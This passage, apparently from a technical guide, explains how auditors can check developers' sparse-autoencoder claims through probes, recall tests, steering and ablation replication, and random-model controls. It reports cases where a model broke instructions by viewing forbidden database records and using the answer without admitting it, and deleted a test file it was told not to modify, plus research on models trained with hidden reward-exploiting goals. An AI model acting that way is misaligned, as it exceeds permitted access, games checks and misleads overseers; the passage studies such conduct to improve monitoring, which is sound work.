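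Published comparisons have mostly favoured probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers built on latents with classifiers built on raw activations across 113 datasets, including under difficult conditions such as scarce data and wrong labels. The latents gave no consistent advantage. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). The team's linear probes detected harmful intent in prompts almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, where classifiers using a few latents did noticeably worse.

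Probes can also perform poorly. Anthropic built one for evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview from the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts, and found it somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated with the activation verbalizer. A probe also detects only the concept it was trained to detect, whereas a dictionary can reveal something nobody thought to look for. If a probe outperforms a latent, that therefore doesn't refute the latent's label, but it does undermine a claim that the latent is a good monitor for a concept the developer could already define and collect examples of.

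### When a latent stays silent

Developers also draw conclusions from inactive latents, and the Mythos Preview card contains two such cases. In one, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, but it wrote a search query so broad that the answer to its task appeared in the results. It then used the answer without admitting it. No concerning latents were active while it wrote the query, which Anthropic took as a sign that the query was an accident.

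In the other case, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. On about 10% of the tokens, the activation verbalizer described thoughts about how a grader would react, but no latent for awareness of a grader was active. This time Anthropic suspected the problem lay in the dictionary, perhaps because it was too small to have learned such a latent.

Both judgements may be correct, but if the dictionary can miss awareness of a grader, it could also have missed an intention to cheat. An inactive latent is informative only if it would have been active had the concept been present, so the strength of the evidence depends on the latent's recall. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the broad query was deliberate. If the relevant latents have a recall of 90%, finding them inactive reduces this to about 1%. If their recall is 40%, it falls only to about 6%, and if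 they are never active for this kind of cheating, it stays at 10%.

To measure recall in this setting, the auditor needs positive controls, inputs where the concept is known to be present. For the database case, these would be transcripts where the model openly plans to write a broad query to see the answer. The latents should be active while it writes the query, not only after the answer appears. The auditor should then remove the open statement of intent and test again, since the developer claims to have ruled out a silent intention. If the latents are active on all of 60 varied controls, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the latents' recall on such cases is at least about 95%.

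An auditor can't settle claims about a model's hidden goals with inputs alone, because nobody knows for certain what goals an ordinary model has. Researchers can get around this by deliberately training a goal into a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known errors in reward models, the models that grade answers during training. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it, without telling them the objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, using sparse dictionaries among other tools. The fourth team, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed.

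An auditor can test a developer's monitor on a model deliberately trained to have a hidden goal. If the latents meant to detect hidden goals stay inactive on that model, their inactivity on the production model is very weak evidence that it has no hidden goal. A pass is less informative than a failure, because deliberate training may leave a much clearer trace than a goal that developed by accident. Before the test, the auditor should recompute the dictionary's explained variance on the altered model. If the extra training has changed the activations so much that the dictionary no longer reconstructs them well, the latents may stay inactive for that reason alone.

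## Rerunning steering and ablation experiments

To test a developer's claim that a latent controls a behaviour, or that the model relies on that latent, the auditor has to change the latent and observe the effect. The arithmetic takes one line, but two people who both steer "with a coefficient of 5" can make changes that differ by a factor of ten.

### Changing one latent and keeping the rest

Suppose latent i has the value z_i on some token and the auditor wants it to have the value v. Templeton and colleagues split the activation x into the rebuilt activation x̂ and the error term x − x̂. They change the latent inside the rebuilt part and then add the error term back:

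x' = x̂ + (v − z_i) d_i + (x − x̂) = x + (v − z_i) d_i

The rebuilt activation cancels out, so the only change is a step along one decoder direction. Setting v = 0 ablates the feature. Steering usually uses a large positive v, but v can also be negative, even though the encoder never produces negative values.

Some code leaves out the error term and passes the edited x̂ to the rest of the model. This mixes the effect of the latent with the effect of bad reconstruction. In the two-number example from the first section, the activation (4.6, 2.8) had a bridge strength of 5 and a French strength of 2, and the French latent had the value 1.5. Ablating that latent gives:

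- (4.6, 2.8) − 1.5 × (0.8, −0.6) = (3.4, 3.7) with the error term, which leaves bridges at 5 and French at 0.5.
- (2.7, 3.6) without the error term, which leaves bridges at 4.5 and French at 0.

Dropping the error term weakened the bridge signal, which the ablation was not meant to change. Keeping the error term left a quarter of the French signal in place, because the dictionary had reconstructed only three quarters of it. Keeping the error term is still the better experiment, but it can remove less of a concept than the word "ablation" suggests. If the developer dropped the error term, the auditor should compare the result with a model that runs on the reconstruction x̂ with no latent changed, not with the untouched model.

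### What "a coefficient of 5" can mean

Say the latent's current value is 2 and its highest observed value is 10.

| Meaning of "5" | New value if the latent is at 2 | New value if it is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp to five times the maximum | 50 | 50 |
| Add five times the maximum | 52 | 50 |
| Add five times the current value | 12 | 0 |
| Add five times the decoder direction | 7 | 5 |
| Clamp to 5 | 5 | 5 |

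Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic clamp a latent to a multiple of its maximum activation. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) instead add a multiple of the maximum in *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods. An auditor who misread Anthropic's convention as adding a multiple of the latent's current value would find that steering the Golden Gate Bridge latent has no effect on most prompts, because the latent is inactive there and the added amount is zero. Clamping to a modest value can also mislead, because it raises the latent where its activation is below that value and lowers it where its activation is above it.

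A latent's maximum activation depends on which texts the developer searched and whether they included the start-of-text marker. It also depends on the length of the latent's decoder direction, d_i. Anthropic's training doesn't force these directions to have length one, so Templeton and colleagues define a latent's activation as the encoder's output, z_i, multiplied by the length of d_i. An auditor who takes z_i straight from the encoder and the maximum from Anthropic's figures would be mixing two units.

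Even an unambiguous steering strength is hard to interpret without the size of the activations it is added to. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured average activation lengths of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B, at the layers they steered. A step of length 100 is about 6% of the length of a typical activation in Qwen and nearly three times that length in Llama. In Qwen, the average was about 840 on the tokens of the reply, so the same step disturbs the reply about twice as much as the prompt. The auditor should ask for the length of the step and report it as a share of the activation's length.

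### Other settings that have to match

The auditor needs to intervene at the same layer and token positions as the developer. Templeton and colleagues changed the latent at every position for every input, while Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, intervened only at the last token of each text. Intervening at every position also changes how the model processes the instructions, which can have a very different effect from changing only the next-word prediction.

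The prompt format matters because Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet in its usual human-and-assistant format, and a bare prompt might produce different results. The auditor also needs the sampling temperature, the maximum reply length, and the number of samples the developer drew for each prompt. Developers often leave out the number of samples, although it can affect how strong the evidence from a published example is. If steering produces a behaviour in 10% of samples, a developer who draws 20 has an 88% chance of seeing it at least once.

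### First stage: the published prompts

The auditor starts by rerunning the published prompts with the published settings. At temperature zero, one run per prompt is enough, allowing for the rounding differences described earlier. At higher temperatures, the published text is only one sample and may be unusually favourable, so the auditor should draw perhaps 100 samples per prompt and count how many show the reported behaviour.

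If the behaviour doesn't appear, the auditor and developer can compare the edited activation x' for a single token. A mismatch suggests a difference in the coefficient, the scale or the layer. If x' matches but the outputs still differ, the cause is probably the prompt format, the positions or the sampling.

Some published effects are fragile even when the work is done correctly. Templeton and colleagues steered with the latent for code errors described in the first section. When they clamped it to a large positive value on bug-free code, the model predicted an error message that the code would not produce. When they clamped it to a large negative value on buggy code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. When they also added ">>>" to the end of the prompt, to mark a new line of code, the model rewrote the code without the bug. They warn that this last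 result is sensitive to the details of the prompt, so an auditor could reproduce it exactly and still learn little about how often the latent makes the model repair code.

### Second stage: new prompts

To find out how often steering works, the auditor needs several hundred prompts that the developer hasn't used. Suppose a developer claims that raising the guilt latent from the previous section makes the model more likely to admit a mistake. The auditor could write 400 prompts in which the model has made a mistake, use half to choose a steering strength, and measure the effect on the other half. Using the same prompts for both would exaggerate the effect, because the strength that scores best usually does so partly by luck.

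The auditor needs to test several steering strengths because some latents need a larger coefficient than others. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, picked 100 latents related to refusal from a Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma-2-2B. For each, they looked for the smallest coefficient that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. A coefficient of 2 was enough for only 23 latents, and 10 was enough for 88. The other 12 did not reach the threshold even at 20. An auditor who tested only at 2 would have missed 65 latents that work at higher coefficients.

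The effect can also change direction as the strength increases. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen3-1.7B with a latent whose top examples were "as an AI" disclaimers. Without steering, the model gave such a disclaimer in 87.5% of replies to questions about its identity. Raising the strength to 1,000 reduced this to zero, the opposite of what one would predict from the latent's label alone. At 500, the model often spoke like a contemplative philosopher instead, although only a minority of those replies were fully coherent.

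Scorers should see steered and control outputs in random order without knowing which is which. They should score whether the behaviour is present separately from whether the text is coherent and answers the prompt. A simple automatic scorer can miss much of an effect. Khan and colleagues counted refusals by searching for keywords, which found only 57.5% of them. At that detection rate, with no false positives, a true difference of 15 percentage points in refusal rate would appear as 8.6 points.

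Language models make better scorers, but they also miss things. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used the AxBench judge to score steered replies. In one example from the paper's appendix, the judge gave a reply steered with a latent labelled "ornitology" (*sic*) zero for presence of the concept, even though the reply described Walt Disney starting life as "a rather plain, mousey-looking bird". Auditors should therefore check a random sample of the judge's scores.

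An auditor needs to include degenerate outputs when calculating how often a behaviour occurs. Khan and colleagues removed about 24% of outputs at layer 20 as degenerate before calculating refusal rates. If 24 of 100 outputs are degenerate and 38 show the behaviour, removing the degenerate ones raises the rate from 38% to 50%. Filters also miss many degenerate outputs. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings in which the usual detectors, which look for loops and very short replies, flagged nothing, although the vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal.

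### Controls

Steering a model's activations far enough in any direction will change what the model writes, so the auditor needs to know what it would have written in response to the same prompts under a different intervention.

| Control | What it means if the control does as well |
|---|---|
| Random latents, active about as often and pushed by the same length | The effect isn't specific to the named latent |
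| Random directions, pushed by the same length | Almost any disturbance of this size produces the behaviour |
| Difference-of-means vector | The effect may be real, but nobody needs the dictionary to get it |
| Plain instruction in the prompt | The model will do this on request, so steering has no practical advantage here |

The auditor should calculate the length of the steering step for the named latent and apply the same length to the control latents. Clamping each latent to ten times its own maximum can produce steps of different lengths. If the named latent has a maximum of 10 and a control has a maximum of 2, the steps are 100 and 20.

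Random directions are weaker controls than random latents because most of them have little recognisable effect. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which uses dictionaries to study a model's assistant persona, compares the two at three depths. Between 69% and 85% of random directions had no consistent effect, compared with 21% to 26% of real latents. The real latents had already passed several filters that the random directions had not, which makes the gap look larger. Some random directions pushed the model toward a recognisable concept, such as "Burdens". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that random directions reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third, so the auditor should also include an unsteered run.

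If the developer searched thousands of latents for one that steers well, the auditor should run the same search over control directions, because comparing that latent with a single random direction would favor the latent. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) describes such controls for steering experiments on games, including eight random dictionaries from which the researchers selected directions in the same way. The best learned intervention beat the strongest control by 2.44% of the improvement that an oracle achieved, short of the 5% the researchers had required in advance.

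The comparison with the difference-of-means vector should also be fair. Templeton and colleagues found that this vector failed in five of seven cases, but they built each one from only one or two examples of the concept and as many without it. They point out that most uses wouldn't be limited to so few examples. Wu and colleagues used 72 of each. The auditor should use at least that many and choose the vector's strength on the same prompts as the latent's.

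### A difference of 15 points

Suppose 60% of 200 outputs steered with the guilt latent admit the mistake, compared with 45% of 200 outputs steered with a matched random latent. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates and n₁ and n₂ as the numbers of outputs, the 95% interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

The 95% interval here is 0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.24/200 + 0.2475/200), or 0.15 ± 0.097, so the true difference is probably between 5 and 25 percentage points. The auditor can say that the named latent did better than this control, but not precisely how much better. With 50 outputs in each group, the interval would run from −4 to 34 points. Because that range includes zero, the auditor could not conclude that the latent did better.

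The unsteered rate affects how to interpret this result. If the model admits the mistake in 10% of replies without steering, the named latent added 50 percentage points and the random latent added 35, so most of the apparent effect would have nothing to do with guilt.

The formula assumes that the outputs are independent, which they are not if the auditor drew 20 replies to each of ten prompts. If replies to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 200 outputs then carry about as much information as 42 independent ones, and the interval widens to about −6 to 36. Drawing one reply to each of 200 prompts requires the same number of outputs and gives a much more precise estimate.

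Comparing against one random latent is also unreliable, because that latent might have an unusually strong or weak effect. It is better to use at least 20 control latents and rank the named latent among them. If the named latent were no different from the controls, it would have only a one in 21 chance of beating all 20. The auditor should publish the results for every steering strength, since five independent comparisons, each with a 5% false positive rate, have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive.

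### Side effects and loss of ability

Steering can produce the promised behaviour while damaging the model in other ways. Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in a 2024 case study on reducing social bias. As Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen summarise it, the study found a "sweet spot" of steering strengths outside which the model's abilities declined. It also found that steering affected behaviour unrelated to the target, and that some latents had steering effects that didn't match the texts that activated them. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering made replies less relevant to the instruction with every steering method they tested.

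The auditor should therefore run a standard ability test with and without steering, at the strength the developer recommends. Ma and colleagues did this on a small scale, using two tests and three supposed reasoning latents in Gemma-3-12B. None of the latents improved the score on either test, and steering with one of them cut the score on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing among four answers would score 25%, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers. Ma and colleagues add that a gain wouldn't have proved much, because earlier work raised scores on such tests by inserting simple words.

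Duan offers two more detailed measures. Stability is how consistently a latent shifts the model's next-token scores in the same direction across texts. Collateral spread is the number of latents in a later layer that change by more than a set threshold, relative to the size of the effect on those scores.

Duan's stability measure has a signed and an absolute version, which can give very different scores. Suppose steering raises the score of one word by 1 on the first text and lowers it by 0.5 on the second, for an average rise of 0.25. The effect on the first text is in the same direction as the average, so it counts as +1. The effect on the second is in the opposite direction, so it counts as −1, and the signed stability is 0. The absolute version ignores the minus sign and gives 1, the highest possible score. Duan used the absolute version to select latents, but an auditor checking a claim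 that a latent increases some behaviour should use the signed one.

Duan mainly aimed to predict side effects before steering, from properties such as how crowded a decoder direction's neighbourhood is. Duan measured 300 latents in each of four models. On new texts, the latents predicted to be clean did better on both stability and collateral spread in GPT-2 small, but only on stability in Pythia-70M and only on collateral spread in Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma-2-2B the benefit was partial and limited to collateral spread. The useful predictors also differed between models, so an auditor could use these predictions to decide which latents to test first, but not to skip the test.

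### Why published comparisons disagree

AxBench is the best-known evidence against steering with dictionaries. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope dictionaries and tried to make Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B include each concept in replies to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each reply three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

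| Method | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA (finetuning a small set of added weights) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction learned from labelled examples) | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Sparse dictionary | 0.165 |

A method would get the same score as the dictionary if 11% of its replies scored 1.5 and the rest scored zero. In concept-by-concept comparisons, the difference of means beat the dictionary 58.7% of the time according to the paper's table, but 61.6% according to its text. Wu and colleagues concede that bad labels partly explain the dictionary's weaker performance, because the automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas.

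Jørgensen and Hansen replied in May 2026 that dictionaries can do much better. They took posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, found latents whose activity matched the tags users had given the posts, and clamped those latents in Gemma-2-9B. On several forums the latents scored about as well as the LoRA result from AxBench, but prompting still did better. They claim in their full title that dictionaries "can outperform simple baselines", which seems fair if the baseline is the difference of means but not if it is an instruction in the prompt.

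The two results are less contradictory than the titles suggest. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 randomly chosen latents, using the published labels for those latents, they got scores close to those in AxBench. Their steering method therefore can't explain much of the improvement, which must come mainly from the choice of latents and labels. They kept at most the 50 best-matching pairs of latent and tag, and required each tag to appear at least 50 times. Wu and colleagues had to find a latent for every concept on their list. When they used labelled examples to pick the latent that best detected each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Jørgensen and Hansen probably did better in large part because they could drop concepts that had no good latent.

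Jørgensen and Hansen's labels were also easier. Prompting scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on the AxBench concepts. LoRA might have too, but they took its score from AxBench and didn't rerun it on the tags, which weakens the claim to match LoRA. They also say that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues write that they chose the strength separately for each concept. The method also didn't work everywhere. *Steering LLMs?* reports no good steering of Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope dictionaries, although Ronge and colleagues steered the same model toward coffee with those dictionaries.

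AxBench estimates how well a dictionary steers when somebody picks a concept from its list of labels, while Jørgensen and Hansen show how well it can steer when somebody first looks for the concepts it handles best. If a developer claims that users can steer with any labelled latent, the auditor should test a random sample of labels. The average over 500 other latents is irrelevant if the developer claims only that one named latent works.

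A dictionary's interpretability score gives an auditor only a weak indication of how well it will steer. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 dictionaries for three models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each dictionary for interpretability with SAEBench and for steering with AxBench's method. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.298, which means that the more interpretable dictionary also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

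The relationship was stronger in the sparsest dictionaries, with a correlation of 0.54 at about 50 active latents per token. At about 520 it was −0.22, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence about the next token. This raised steering scores by about 53% over the best earlier selection method, but they also tried several subsets for each dictionary and kept the best, which would raise the score somewhat on its own. Among the selected latents, the correlation with interpretability was about zero. These are averages for whole dictionaries, so we can't tell from them how often a clearly labelled latent fails to steer. Even so, good interpretability scores don't justify skipping the steering test in an audit.

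### What a steering effect shows

If steering with the named latent produces more of the behaviour on new prompts than steering with the matched controls, the auditor has good evidence that pushing the model along this direction can cause the behaviour. Templeton and colleagues reasonably argue that this also supports the label. They chose each label by looking only at texts where the latent was active, then steered on prompts where it was inactive. The model behaved as the label predicted, which would be unlikely if the label were wrong.

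Even if steering with a latent produces a behaviour, the model may not ordinarily use that latent to produce it. Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp latents beyond their observed range to get interesting results. They suspect that related latents normally become active together, so raising only one requires a larger increase. But a latent clamped to ten times its observed maximum has a value it never reached in the dictionary's training data, and the model may respond in a way it otherwise never would.

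Steering strongly with one latent also affects others. If two decoder directions of length one have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a step of 50 along the first is also a step of 25 along the second. Khan and colleagues found that latents with close neighbours tended to need smaller coefficients, with rank correlations as strong as −0.55. They suggest that the neighbours help when they share the target behaviour. The effect may therefore come from a group of latents, only one of which the developer has named.

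A successful steering experiment is enough for a developer that wants to switch a behaviour on or off, but it only weakly supports arguments from inactive latents, like those in the previous section.

### Ablation on natural inputs

Ablation comes closer than steering to testing what the model ordinarily does, because the auditor removes a latent that is already active. For the guilt latent, the auditor would collect a few hundred prompts on which the model admits a mistake and the latent is active without steering. Setting the latent to zero should make the admission less likely. The auditor can compare the probability of the same reply before and after ablation, which avoids the noise from sampling new text.

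As a control, the auditor should ablate other latents that are active on the same tokens and contribute vectors of similar length. The auditor should exclude the beginning-of-sequence token, where an unusually large activation can produce an ablation effect by itself. The auditor can also test the code on a text where the latent is never active. In that case z_i and v are both zero, so x' equals x and the output should not change. If it does, the code probably omits the error term.

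Ablating every active latent one at a time is slow, but an approximation can shorten the list. Ablation changes the activation by −z_i d_i. If g is the gradient of the answer's score (how fast the score changes as each number in the activation changes), the expected drop is about

z_i (g · d_i)

The auditor can calculate the gradient g once per text and use it to estimate the effect of ablating each latent. This estimate is called attribution. On the two prompts where Templeton and colleagues ablated every active latent, attribution had a correlation of about 0.81 with the true effect. The auditor can rank latents by attribution, then ablate the top few to confirm their effects.

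A clear drop in the behaviour, larger than the controls produce, is evidence that the model was using the latent on those texts. If the behaviour doesn't drop, the result is harder to interpret, because other parts of the model may compensate. Suppose two latents each add 3 to the score for admitting a mistake, and the model admits it whenever the total exceeds 2. Removing either latent leaves a score of 3, so the model still admits the mistake. The auditor would have to remove both to see that the model depends on them. The error term can also preserve part of the concept, as it did with French, and later layers may restore what the ablation removed.

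Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen pushed down three latents in Qwen3-1.7B, for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Pushing down any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but pushing down all three made the model write sentences with placeholders where the content should have been. The combined push was nearly twice as large as the single ones, so they compared it with random pushes of similar size. A strict detector found placeholder text in 7 of 72 replies with the three latents and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions. The researchers pushed the latents well below zero, which is harsher than ablation, so setting them to zero might do less damage.

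If ablating a single latent has no effect, the auditor should ablate it together with the latents most similar to it and compare the result with ablating random groups of the same size. The auditor should choose the group before seeing any results, because ablating more and more latents will eventually disrupt the model's behavior. If ablating the group has no more effect than ablating random groups, the auditor should report that the claim that the model relies on the latent is unsupported, even if steering with the latent works every time.

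## Comparing the results with random models and random dictionaries

The auditor repeats the developer's scoring procedure on a model or dictionary that is wholly or partly random, which researchers call a null control. Unless the control scores lower, a high interpretability score is not evidence that the developer's dictionary has found something the model learned.

Suppose 95% of dictionaries that capture learned concepts score at least 0.85, but so do 90% of dictionaries that capture none. If an auditor starts out 50% confident that a dictionary captures learned concepts, a score that high should raise the probability only to 95/(95 + 90), or 51%. If just 5% of the dictionaries that capture none scored that high, the same score would raise it to 95%. The auditor can't tell which of these situations applies from the developer's score alone.

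### What to randomise

The auditor can train an ordinary dictionary on the activations of a model with random weights. Those activations depend on the text and the model's architecture, but not on training. Alternatively, the auditor can train a dictionary on the real model's activations while keeping part of the dictionary fixed at its random starting values. In most of these controls the dictionary still learns something, which limits what they can test.

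| Control | What is random | What still learns |
|---|---|---|
| Random model | All the model's weights | The whole dictionary |
| Random model with trained embeddings | All weights except the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output | The whole dictionary, using word vectors the model learned |
| Frozen decoder | The decoder directions | The encoder, which decides when each latent is active |
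| Soft-frozen decoder | The decoder directions, which can move only a limited distance from their random start | The encoder, and the directions within that limit |
| Frozen encoder | The encoder's weights | The activation thresholds and the decoder directions |
| Fully random dictionary | Encoder and decoder | Nothing, apart from a threshold set to match L0 |

The procedure is the same for all of them:

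1. The auditor writes down which control will test which claim, and how large a difference would count.
2. The auditor trains the developer's recipe and the control on the same texts in the same order, with the same number of latents and the same L0.
3. The auditor draws live latents at random from both dictionaries, mixes them, and has the same raters score them blind.
4. The auditor repeats this from several random seeds. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), for example, uses five seeds for trained dictionaries and five for dictionaries with random decoders.

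If the developer's dictionary is too large to retrain, the auditor should train a smaller one by the same recipe and compare the control with it. If a small control were compared with the developer's large dictionary, any difference could come from either learning or size.

### Dictionaries for models that learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on Pythia, a family of open models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained dictionaries on each normal model and on four altered versions:

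- a model with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model, fed a new random vector for every token, so that the same word never looked the same twice

The last version checks that the scoring can fail, since no description should predict a latent that responds to noise.

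For each dictionary, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters described 100 random latents and took the fuzzing test, in which it judged whether the right tokens were highlighted. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly highlighted example above an incorrectly highlighted one, so chance is 0.5. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise version scored near chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar.

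The scores of trained and randomised models overlapped less in small models, where the randomised versions scored relatively low. This fits Anthropic's earlier finding, from 2023, that automated scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. An auditor therefore can't assume that a random control will score about as well as the trained model, and has to run the control on the model being audited.

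Heap and colleagues suggest that a random model might produce readable latents because the text is already sparse. Suppose the activation entering a layer is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions for different words and z has only a few non-zero entries. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is Wx = (WD)z. The directions change but z stays the same, so a dictionary can still be trained to look for z. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, and in small experiments random networks sometimes seemed to make their inputs sparser. The researchers leave open whether their results are explained by sparsity already in the text or sparsity added by the network.

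The latents did differ in how many distinct tokens activated them. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy:

H = −Σ_t p_t log₂ p_t

Here p_t is the share of a latent's activation that falls on token t, measured on its strongest examples. A latent active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, but it was usually lower in the randomised models and didn't rise in the same way. One latent from an untrained Pythia-6.9B was active on "papers", whether the text was about abrasive papers, student essays or vehicle documents. Such a latent is easy to describe accurately, but it shows only that the model's activations differ between tokens.

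The noise version had high entropy too, so high entropy alone doesn't mean that a latent is abstract. But the trained model had some latents that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions, whereas in the randomised models, descriptions generally got worse as the number of tokens grew. An auditor could therefore compare the trained and random dictionaries on high-entropy latents alone, where recognising one word isn't enough to match the description.

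A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted these results but attributed them partly to the automated scoring. The data give that explanation some support. When Heap and colleagues trained tiny dictionaries on Pythia-1B, explained variance was clearly worse, but the interpretability scores were similar to those of normal dictionaries, which makes the scores less useful to a developer. Heap and colleagues also say they don't claim that dictionaries fail to capture what trained models learn.

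### Good reconstruction with the wrong directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested dictionaries on artificial activations built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together to make each activation. They then trained four dictionary designs, each with the correct number of latents and the correct L0. They counted a true direction as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

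In the easier version, all 3,200 directions were equally common. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents per activation, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, with BatchTopK finding only three.

The harder version made some directions thousands of times more common than others, which is closer to real data. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

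A dictionary that finds only the most common 7–9% of directions still captures a good part of what matters for reconstruction, because those directions account for roughly 50–60% of all activity with the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues chose. But it would be a poor tool for finding a rare concept such as deception. Frequency also can't be the whole explanation for the missed directions, because all directions were equally common in the easier version and three designs still missed nearly all of them.

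The researchers suspect that TopK did well because its strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. They attribute its success to the artificial setting, since TopK had no similar advantage over the random baselines on a real model.

### Partly random dictionaries on real models

Korznikov and colleagues then trained dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, along with baselines that had a frozen decoder, a soft-frozen decoder or a frozen encoder. They write in their abstract that the baselines "match" fully trained dictionaries, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Probing measures how well the single best latent detects a concept. Causal editing is the RAVEL test, which changes one fact and checks that others stay the same.

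The baseline scores in the abstract don't all come from the same baseline. These are the results for BatchTopK dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma, with the standard deviation over three seeds:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.554 ± 0.028 |
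| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 ± 0.013 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |

The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for editing from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline comes close to the fully trained dictionary on every measure. The soft-frozen dictionary leaves 21.5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 14.8% for the fully trained one, so its reconstruction error is 45% larger.

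The auditor should choose the control for each claim in advance. Picking the best of several baselines for each score makes it more likely that a baseline will match the dictionary, just as picking the best of several dictionaries would make the developer's results look better than they are.

### What the controls could still learn

Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal of Korznikov and colleagues. The most obvious objection is that a partly trained dictionary has still learned something, and their own data are enough to assess it.

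The objection is sound for the frozen decoder. Its encoder is still trained without restriction and can learn to detect real concepts. Probing and automated interpretation depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. This is why shuffling the decoder directions hardly changed the probing score in Chanin's experiment, described earlier. A good probing score for a frozen decoder therefore doesn't show that probing gives good scores to random latents.

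The frozen encoder is a better control for these two scores, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, while the fully trained dictionary averaged 0.90. The frozen encoder's probing score of 0.638 is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores to the size of the dictionary, because some of its 73,728 latents will match almost any concept by chance and the test picks the best one.

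The soft-frozen decoder is harder to judge. Each direction has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary concept lying within reach of any latent is less than one in 10³¹⁵. But a direction can be useful without matching a concept closely. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction that starts at right angles to a concept can move until its cosine similarity with the concept is 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

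The researchers also tried stricter limits. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 with the concept, the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681. It was about 0.56 when the directions couldn't move at all. Small movements therefore seem to be enough for most of the editing score, but the score does depend on them. The result for the soft-frozen decoder shows that editing doesn't require accurate directions, but it doesn't show that random directions are enough.

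A trained dictionary can clearly outperform a fully random one. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares a trained dictionary with a random encoder of the same width and average sparsity, on matching tasks in areas such as formal mathematics and biomedicine. The researchers recorded in advance how many wins would support their claim. The trained dictionary did significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons. The random encoder was a somewhat weak control, because 11% of its latents were never active on the calibration sample, and its median number of active latents was only 50, although its average matched the trained dictionary's. Even so, the result shows that what a dictionary learns can improve performance on some tasks.

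### Real latents behind similar averages

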